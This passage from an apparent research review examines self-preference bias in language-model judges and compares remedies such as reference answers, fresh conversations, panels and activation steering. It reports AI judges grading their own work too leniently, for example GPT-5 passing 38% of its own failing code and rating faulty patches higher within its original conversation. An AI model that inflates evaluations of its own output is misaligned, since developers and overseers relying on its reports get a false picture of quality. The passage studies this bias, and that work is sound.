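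In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post on each of ten topics. All three models then picked the best post on each topic when the posts carried no names, the true names, or one of two sets of swapped names. The table shows how often each judge picked its own post under each name. The 25.8% is calculated from the published change.

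| Judge | No name | "Claude" | "ChatGPT" | "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 18.5% |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 51.4% | Not given | 11.3% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | Not clear | 44.7% | 25.8% |

These figures don't fit well with Saraf and colleagues' claim that judges favoured posts they believed to be their own. Gemini chose its own posts far less often under its own name than under Claude's, and ChatGPT chose its own slightly less often under its own name than with no name. Claude preferred posts under its own name, but the other judges also preferred posts under Claude's name. The names' reputations explain these results better than a preference for one's own work does.

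The experiment is small, and the swap changed the names on all three posts at once. For example, when Claude's post carried the name "ChatGPT", Gemini's post carried the name "Claude". Claude's 54.2% therefore also depends on how it judged the other two posts under their new names.

Names moved votes by up to 50 percentage points but ratings by no more than 12. Votes can exaggerate small differences. Suppose a judge rates one model's post at 8.1 and another's at 8.0 on every topic, so the first model gets all the votes. If a name lowers the first model's ratings by 0.2 points, that model gets no votes, although its ratings have changed by only 2% of the scale.

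Newer judges react less to names. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested three judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) on copies of a document that differed only in filename, such as "Document_from_Claude". The judges scored the writing from 0 to 10. Popov first used four texts he had written himself. Putting the judge's own brand in the filename instead of a rival's changed the average score by −0.04 points for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini.

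These averages are small, but the effects on individual texts were sometimes large and went in opposite directions. Claude scored an extract from a book 0.56 points lower under its own name than under rivals' names, and an exam answer 0.75 points higher. The effect also depended on how Popov supplied the file. When the exam answer and its filename were part of the prompt, putting Claude's name in the filename raised the score Claude gave by 0.69 points compared with a neutral filename. When Claude had to open the answer as an uploaded file, adding the name lowered the score by 0.28. That comparison used only one text and one judge, but it suggests that a label effect measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

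Popov then had the three models write 90 texts. Gemini graded its own texts 0.16 points higher under its own name than under a rival's, while GPT and Claude graded theirs only 0.02 points higher. With neutral filenames, Gemini overrated its own texts by 0.55 points and GPT by 0.34, but Claude underrated its own by 0.28. For these judges, the content of a text affected the grade much more than the name on it.

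Ansari and colleagues found the same with medical answers. They had the eight judges rerank the answers to 200 of their questions, this time with each answer's model named. With the names hidden, judges had placed their own answers to these questions 1.24 positions higher than outside judges did. With the names visible, the gap fell to 1.15. The fall of 0.09 positions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15) is unlikely to be chance, but it removes only about 8% of the bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias fell the most, from 0.78 to 0.54, and all eight judges still favoured their own answers.

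This measure can't detect the effect of a reputation that all judges share. Suppose every judge, including Qwen, ranks an answer one place lower when it carries Qwen's name. Qwen's own ranking of it falls from 5th to 6th, and the outside average falls from 6th to 7th, so the measured bias is one position with or without the name. The judges might therefore have reacted strongly to names without the measure showing it.

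### Grading in the conversation that produced the work

Developers often ask a model to check its work right after it finishes. The work already appears in the conversation as the model's own reply, so developers don't have to tell the model who wrote it.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this changes how models grade code. They gave models real software problems that an older model had failed to solve, and each model wrote a patch, which is a piece of code meant to fix the problem. The project's own tests determined whether the patch worked. The model then rated its correctness from 1 to 10 in one of three ways:

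- **Fresh conversation:** the user's message contains the patch and asks for a rating.
- **Same reply:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- **Next reply:** the patch appears as the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

When GPT-5 graded its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.89 in the same reply and 0.92 in the next reply. So it ranked a faulty patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a fresh conversation and 8% to 11% of the time in the original conversation, mainly because it rated faulty patches higher in the original conversation. Its ratings for working patches rose less, perhaps partly because they had less room to rise.

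The same model grades the same patches in all three cases, so shared blind spots can't explain the drop. The format alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it graded GPT-5's patches as if they were its own. Claude may be a better judge of these patches, but Khullar and colleagues also compared many pairs of models and found that ratings rose most when the judge really had written the patch.

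Telling judges who wrote a patch made much less difference. In fresh conversations, the researchers told each judge that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each judge's average ratings in these three cases were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. But the researchers used different patches for this test and asked about security instead of correctness, so the results aren't directly comparable to the fall in AUROC.

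Reviewers can judge poorly even in a fresh conversation. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also started in one but did barely better than chance, perhaps because the software repairs they judged were harder to check.

### Whose mistake is it?

If the bias depends on the model having written the work, then in the original session the model should find errors added by someone else more easily than its own. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tests this indirectly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then checked the work for errors, either in the same session or in a new one.

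Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors that the model found. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing twice in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than reviewing in a new session.

This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding, because the planted errors weren't the model's own. But Song's data are weak. Song excluded one run because most of its supposed findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results files. With that run included, reviewing in a new session would have been significantly better than a single review in the original session. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified.

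Other evidence suggests that presenting an answer as a model's own can raise its confidence even in an answer it would never have given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured models' confidence in all four options of each question. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. On average, they added up to between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers, depending on how the researchers asked, and to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own.

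Most of the models tested were fairly small, but GPT-5.2 also gave ratings 8 to 22 points higher for answers presented as its own. In one version of the test, the wording changed along with the answer's position. The researchers asked how sure the model was that "your answer" was correct in one case and "the answer" in the other. Part of the increase may therefore come from telling the model that the answer was its own.

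*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change an answer after giving it. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and then gave a final answer. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that choice with "xx". Without any advice, it never changed an answer it could see. The model may have favored the answer because it was its own, but any answer it could see might have influenced it similarly.

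### What could explain the differences?

The experiments that labeled work with an author conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Chae and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 points, about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, and the effect for research proposals was 0.20 points, about 2% of the distance from 1 to 10. The half-point range that Khullar and colleagues consider small is 5% of their scale, so their test could have contained an effect as large as the one for research proposals.

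The wording probably matters too. "Your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author. "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own, and it may not, since most of its training text predates its release. Ansari and colleagues prompted the judges to act as an expert American doctor, which is unlikely to have reminded them of their own names.

Labels may also have more influence on matters of taste. A judge can trace what a patch does but has no similar way to check how original a list of story ingredients is. In the story experiment, the label moved originality scores by 0.53 points but coherence scores by only 0.29, and a judge can partly check coherence by looking for contradictions. Even on school mathematics problems, where answers can be checked, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that average confidence was 10 to 20 points higher for answers presented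 as the model's own.

A judge can score its own answer higher without ranking it higher. If it gives its own answer an 8 and the next best a 7, an extra 0.2 points for authorship won't change the order, but it will if the two answers are almost tied. Ansari and colleagues asked for rankings of eight answers, some of them far apart in quality, so a small increase in a judge's opinion of its own answer might not have changed its rank.

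None of this explains why GPT-5 judged its patches less accurately in the original conversation. Models may tend to stay consistent with earlier turns, so that after a reply presents a patch as a solution, a high rating is a more natural continuation than an admission that the patch is broken. If so, Claude should have overrated GPT-5's patches when they appeared as its own replies. Perhaps the effect is strong only when a patch resembles what the judge would have written.

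Researchers could separate these explanations by taking patches that either pass or fail their tests and independently varying who wrote the patch, whom the prompt names as the author, and whether the patch appears in the judge's own reply or in the user's message. Existing experiments cover only some of the eight resulting conditions, and they use different models and tasks.

### Are people similar?

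GPT-5 graded its own patches more accurately in a fresh conversation. Similarly, people in Trouche and colleagues' study judged their own arguments more accurately when they thought someone else had written them.

Many of those people also defended answers that weren't theirs. Similarly, in the story experiment, a false "own" label affected the judges' scores as much as a true one. But the scores changed by less than half a point on average, and because story ingredients have no right answer, we can't tell whether the labels made the judges less accurate.

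The experiment with people had no unlabelled condition, so it can't show whether people are too easy on their own arguments or too hard on everyone else's. In the story experiment, most judges were both, and the penalty for other models' work was usually larger than the bonus for their own.

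## Which remedies work on AI judges, and do the human ones carry over?

A judge can be unbiased and still fail to recognize the better answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 20 models preferred their own answers to equally good answers by others. Llama 3.2 3B showed almost no preference either way, but when one of two answers was clearly better, it picked that answer only 51% of the time, which is about chance. A good remedy therefore has to bring a judge's verdicts closer to an outside standard as well as reduce its bias.

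### Reference answers

Medical students graded their own stitches much more accurately after watching a benchmark performance. The nearest equivalent for an AI judge is a reference answer, a correct solution that the developer puts in the prompt next to the answer being graded.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) used 200 questions. Finance professionals wrote 160 of them with full solutions, which took about an hour per question, and the other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered every question, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers right or wrong. Five of the models then judged the answers using different kinds of reference solution. The wrong references were correct solutions that people had edited to reach a false conclusion.

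The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It covers only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that its answers could also serve as references.

| Reference | All these questions | Questions the judge had answered correctly | Questions the judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
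| Written by GPT-4o, checked by a person | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

On questions the judge had answered wrongly, grading without a reference was about as bad as grading with a wrong one. We would expect this if a judge without a reference uses its own answer as the standard. A judge that wrongly calculates that £100 grows to £200 will mark the correct answer, £265, as wrong, whoever wrote it. If the prompt contains a worked solution that ends in £265, the judge only has to compare two numbers. A reference helps less when the judge can already solve the problem, because its own answer is already a correct standard.

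A model can write the references, but someone has to check them. GPT-4o's checked answers worked nearly as well as the human references. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 of the GPT-4 references that came with the existing test and found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15. A judge's own unchecked answer is a particularly poor reference because it repeats any mistake the judge would have made anyway. GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.16 when it used its own answers as references to compare pairs of responses to questions it couldn't answer.

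Giving an AI judge a good reference can help more than using a stronger model. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could give better verdicts with human references than GPT-4o gave without them.

These results are about accuracy in general, not self-preference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers, but it tested older models such as GPT-3.5. A stronger but indirect argument is that much of the apparent self-preference of older judges came from questions they couldn't answer, which is where references help most.

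### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference is useful only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones and telling the judge to grade by the reference. For example, if the reference for "What is the capital of France?" were "Rome", the judge should accept "Rome" and reject "Paris". The table shows accuracy on science questions when the wrong reference came from a random other question with the same type of answer.

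| Judge | With the correct reference | With a random wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, because half of the answers match the reference. GPT-4o seems to have come close to doing this, rejecting "Paris" because it didn't match the reference and "Rome" because it was false. Lee and colleagues found that judges' accuracy fell most on answers that matched the wrong reference. Accuracy fell less when the wrong references were more plausible, and GPT-4o scored 77.1% with those.

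Despite this result, a correct reference may still override a judge's own wrong answer, and so help against self-preference. In the same paper, when a judge had answered a question wrongly, its accuracy was nearly the same whether the reference was the correct answer or its own wrong one. This may be because judges hold their mistaken beliefs less firmly than their correct ones.

Because GPT-5 follows the reference it is given, it will reject correct answers when that reference is wrong by accident, including some that a judge that follows references less closely might have accepted. Checking the references therefore becomes more important as judges get better at following instructions.

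A developer can test whether a judge uses its references by submitting answers whose correct scores are obvious. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, does this with three extra answers per case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts.

Giving the grader a reference answer has the best evidence of any remedy here, and it helps AI judges as well as people. But reference answers take a lot of work to produce, and they suit questions with a correct answer, such as a compound interest problem, better than open-ended requests, such as writing a poem.

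### Running the code

When the work is a program, a developer can run tests on it instead of asking a judge to read it. In Pombal and colleagues' study, the judges read the code and the tests but did not run them, and GPT-5 marked 38% of its own failures as passes. Running the tests would have caught all of these failures, because a failure was defined as failing the tests.

There seems to be no study of how self-preference changes when a judge sees the results of automated tests. The developer doesn't need the judge's opinion on criteria that the tests cover. The judge still has to assess everything else, such as whether the code is readable, and it could favour its own style there.

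Who writes the tests also matters. As the BOBA experiments showed, a program can pass its author's own tests and still be wrong.

### Explicit criteria

The evidence that rubrics make people's self-grades more accurate is mixed, and the evidence for AI judges is not much better.

Pombal and colleagues compared judging formats using simple instructions such as "no commas". Self-preference was significantly stronger when nine judges compared two answers directly than when they marked each criterion as met or unmet. In a direct comparison, the judge sees its own answer beside another, which may make its own easier to recognise or let a small preference decide the result. But marking criteria was not clearly better than giving each answer a single score, and judging one criterion at a time led to slightly more self-preference than judging them all together.

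This experiment shows that developers can reduce self-preference by grading answers separately. It can't show whether giving judges criteria helps, because the judges received the same criteria in every format. Even the single score was the fraction of criteria that the answer met.

Ansari and colleagues tested judges with and without scoring criteria. In their main experiment, judges scored each medical answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked all eight answers. For 100 of the 620 questions, the judges also ranked the answers without criteria. Without criteria, judges placed their own answers 1.26 positions higher than outside judges did, compared with 1.22 in the main experiment. The rankings with and without criteria agreed on the order of 91.5% of answer pairs and on the best answer 87.1% of the time.

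The researchers go too far when they conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. Their five criteria were very broad, and a judge that likes its own answers can easily call them "complete". It would be harder for the judge to claim that an answer mentions the maximum daily dose if it doesn't. The prompt also told judges that their rankings didn't have to follow their scores, so the criteria could do little to change the rankings.

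On the medical conversations in HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that describe a fault, such as "is overly verbose", than on criteria that describe something desirable. Self-preference was also stronger on topics such as communication and emergency referrals than on following instructions. Removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference in the simple-instructions test, but doing so may also remove the hardest parts of the task.

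Criteria carry over only partly. They are most likely to help when a judge can check them against the text, but they don't remove blind spots. GPT-5 showed a very large bias on code even with completely objective criteria.

### Hiding names, disguising style and starting afresh

Blinding an AI judge can mean removing the authors' names, rewriting the answers to disguise their style, or having the model grade its work in a new conversation.

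Hiding names does much less against self-preference than it did against the bias between countries at *Functional Ecology*. It can't remove a preference that comes from the text, and the judges of medical answers favoured their own about as much without names as with them. Labels did affect the scores for story ingredients, so hiding names is still a sensible precaution, especially since it takes little effort.

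Disguising the text has had inconsistent results. Synonyms and restyling weakened judges' preferences in the experiments described earlier, but having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer strengthened them. A rewrite can also introduce errors or make a weak argument clearer, and then the judge is no longer grading the original answer.

Having a judge grade its own answer in a new conversation is the closest equivalent to the swapped arguments in Trouche and colleagues' experiments. It requires no deception, because the judge has no record of having written the answer. GPT-5 graded its own patches much more accurately this way.

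Of the three forms of blinding, starting a new conversation has the most promising result for self-grading, though Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear gain from it over a single review in the original session. Hiding who wrote a program also doesn't help a judge that can't find the bug.

### How a majority vote removes bias

Developers can also combine the verdicts of several models. Suppose judge A passes 40% of its own faulty programs, while judges B and C pass only 5% of them. All three pass 5% of the faulty programs by other models. The panel passes a program if at least two judges do. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the share of faulty programs that the panel passes is

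$$p_A p_B + p_A p_C + p_B p_C - 2\,p_A p_B p_C$$

where $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the shares that each judge passes. In the last row of the table, the judges are not independent, because all three overlook the same bugs.

| Faulty programs | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By A, independent mistakes | 40% | 5% | 5% | 4.1% |
| By other models, independent mistakes | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.7% |
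| By A, same bugs overlooked by all | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the judges make mistakes independently, the vote reduces A's advantage from 35 percentage points to about 3. The ratio falls much less, from 8 to 5.6, because the panel passes so few faulty programs by other models. If all three judges overlook the same bugs, the vote has no effect.

Voting limits the effect of a single biased judge better than averaging scores does. If one of three judges adds 6 points to the score of its own answer, the panel's average still rises by 2.

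### Real panels

Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest judge in each of five model families and used a majority vote. The table shows the results for code as self-preference ratios, where 1 means equal treatment.

| Model that wrote the code | Ratio when it judged alone | Ratio for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
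| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The panel greatly reduced GPT-5's advantage but left a ratio of 4.18, which is not necessarily bias. The panel passed Gemma's failures less than half as often as those of unrelated models, and five model families, including Gemma's own, are unlikely to share a bias against Gemma. Gemma's bugs are probably easier to spot than other models' bugs, and GPT-5's harder. The panel's ratios therefore seem to reflect how hard the bugs are to spot, as well as any favouritism that remains after the vote.

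Self-preference was already weak on simple instructions. The panel's ratios were mostly a little lower there, but none of the five changes was clearly more than chance.

Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their claim that most of a panel's benefit comes from choosing accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, mixing model families. Across 2,497 possible panels, they tried to predict the average self-preference of the individual members, not the self-preference of the panel's vote. Panels with more accurate members also had members who favoured themselves more, which is the opposite of what the claim implies.

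Even when a model is left out of the vote on its own work, related models can still favour it, as Awuni and colleagues found. They compared panels in which one judge was related to one of the competing models with a panel that had one judge from each of the four families they studied, and the results differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those differences would probably have occurred with any change of judges, because the judges were unstable. Swapping the order of two answers changed the winner 55.4% of the time.

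Adding judges helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is only two. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli whose title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, describes this problem.

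Panels can still improve accuracy. *GPBam* cites a study of German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. The judges had the full grading context in that case, so the panel added to the benefit of a reference.

The human lesson carries over well, including its limitation that more judges don't help with a mistake that none of them can see.

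### More reasoning before the verdict

Some remedies are specific to models or have at most a distant human equivalent. The simplest is to have the judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control for other models' wrong answers, self-preference fell for some judges but seemed to rise for Qwen models, and it rose on the multiple-choice questions overall. Yang, Hu and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes made self-preference slightly stronger.

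Pombal and colleagues varied how much reasoning two commercial models did when they judged simple instructions:

| Judge and reasoning effort | Accuracy | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, default | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, low | 0.92 | 1.56 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, high | 0.92 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5, low | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5, high | 0.92 | 1.60 |

Claude became both more accurate and more biased. This can happen if reasoning helps a judge find other models' mistakes more than its own. Suppose that without reasoning, a judge passes 20% of its own faulty answers and 20% of other models', and that reasoning reduces these rates to 8% and 5%. The ratio of the first rate to the second rises from 1 to 1.6, although the judge now misses far fewer of its own mistakes. A developer who wants to catch faulty answers should prefer the judge with reasoning, while one who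 wants to know which of two similar models is better might prefer it without.

Reasoning didn't help in the closest human experiment either. Trouche and colleagues found that writing an argument for an answer didn't make participants more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. Reasoning isn't a dependable remedy for self-preference, but it is worth using for accuracy, especially with a reference, since the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B followed wrong references far more faithfully than the ordinary version did.

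### Choosing on one quality at a time

Yang, Hu and colleagues propose a method between a rubric and a panel. The judge compares two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and picks a winner on each. The answer that wins at least three of the five wins overall. The idea comes from research on human decisions, which suggests people rely less on overall impressions when they split a complicated choice into parts. A judge that favors an answer mainly for its formatting should have less basis for choosing it on accuracy and logic too.

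To measure self-preference, the researchers first had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed. Its self-preference was

$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{other}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{own}}$ is how often it chose its own answer both times, and $\rho_{\text{other}}$ is how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for instance, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and other models' answers in 43.4%, so its $\beta$ was 0.307.

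The researchers tried the method on four judges with strong self-preference. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but that figure depends heavily on LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The other three must have averaged a reduction below 20%. Even LongCat's remaining $\beta$ of about 0.09 was above 0.08, the researchers' threshold for a large bias.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The paper describes the ordinary method in one place as a one-letter choice between two answers, and in another as separate scores for each answer. If the ordinary method used separate scores, the format changed along with the number of decisions. The researchers also tested the new method only on judges that favoured themselves. Nine of their 20 models disfavoured their own answers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a $\beta$ of −0.229. The new method might make such judges fairer or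 bias them further against themselves.

The side effects seem modest. The researchers report that the judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before, though the method costs more to run. The prompt is promising, but the evidence so far comes from one study.

### Changing the judge's internal state

While a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is running, without retraining it. In the simplest version, a researcher records the activations when the judge wrongly prefers its own answer and when it judges correctly, and takes the difference between the two averages:

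$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{biased}} - \bar{h}_{\text{fair}}$$

During grading, the program then replaces each activation $h$ with $h - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

Roytburg and colleagues applied steering to self-preference in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), and Pombal and colleagues name it as a possible remedy where better criteria aren't enough. But $v$ may represent the judge's uncertainty about hard questions instead of favouritism, unless the researcher chooses the biased examples using the control from Roytburg and colleagues' later paper.

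A second danger is overcorrection. In the earlier example of a strong judge, 94 of its 98 votes for its own answers were correct. If steering made the judge vote for itself less often regardless of answer quality, it would spoil about 23 correct verdicts for each wrong one it fixed. Anyone testing this remedy therefore has to report what happens to the correct votes. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually give to customers of their commercial models.

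### Correcting the results afterwards

A developer can also leave the judge as it is and correct its results. Suppose a judge passes a share $t$ of the criteria that an answer meets and a share $f$ of those it fails. If the true pass rate is $p$, the judge will report

$$q = pt + (1-p)f, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose GPT-5 judges itself and an unrelated model, and each passes 80% of its tests. Assume GPT-5 recognises 98% of passed tests for both models. In Pombal and colleagues' results, it passes 38% of its own failures and 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. It would then report a pass rate of 86% for itself and 78.8% for the other model. With the judge's correct error rates for each model, the formula returns 80% for both. If the developer uses the error rate for the other model's failures on GPT-5 too, the formula returns 87.5% for GPT-5.

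The correction therefore works only if someone estimates the judge's error rates separately for its own work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the two error rates in a more elaborate estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou and others use grades from outside judges to account for the quality of each answer. Roytburg and colleagues object that this method doesn't separate harmful self-preference from a judge's justified preference for its own better answers.

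Statistical correction can fix an average, but it can't identify the 38% of failures that GPT-5 wrongly passed. It also requires trustworthy grades for a sample of the work. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of trustworthy grades needed by more than half.

In people, the equivalent would be subtracting a few points from every student's self-grade, which leaves their order unchanged.

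### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence in people | Evidence in AI judges | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers or benchmarks | Large gain for novices in one study, little or none in others | Large gains in accuracy, most of all on questions the judge can't answer | Yes, if someone checks the references |
| Running tests | Nearly perfect order when pupils marked science tests with a rubric, a loose equivalent | Catches every failure the tests cover, but no direct study of self-preference | Yes, for work that a program can check |
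| Explicit criteria | Mixed | Less bias than in direct comparisons, but strong bias remains on code, and broad criteria made no difference in medicine | Partly |
| Hiding names | Reduced reviewers' bias between countries | Removes the effect of labels, but not the preference for medical answers | Only against labels |
| Disguising style | No close equivalent | Small reductions, and an increase in one experiment | Not applicable |
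| New conversation | People judged their own arguments better when they thought someone else had written them | Large gain for GPT-5 on its own code, no clear gain in another study | Yes, and without deception |
| Panels | More reliable ratings, but no direct test on self-grades | Much less bias on code, but shared mistakes and family preference remain | Yes, if the judges make different mistakes |
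| More reasoning | Writing an argument didn't help in one experiment | More accurate in some tests, with inconsistent effects on self-preference | No clear benefit in either |
| One quality at a time | Borrowed from research on decisions in general | Average reduction of 31.5% in four judges, mostly from one of them | Too early to say |
| Activation steering | None | May target uncertainty instead of bias, and could spoil correct verdicts | Not applicable |
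| Statistical correction | Can remove average bias, but not errors in order | Can correct pass rates if the error rates for the judge's own work are known | Yes, for averages only |
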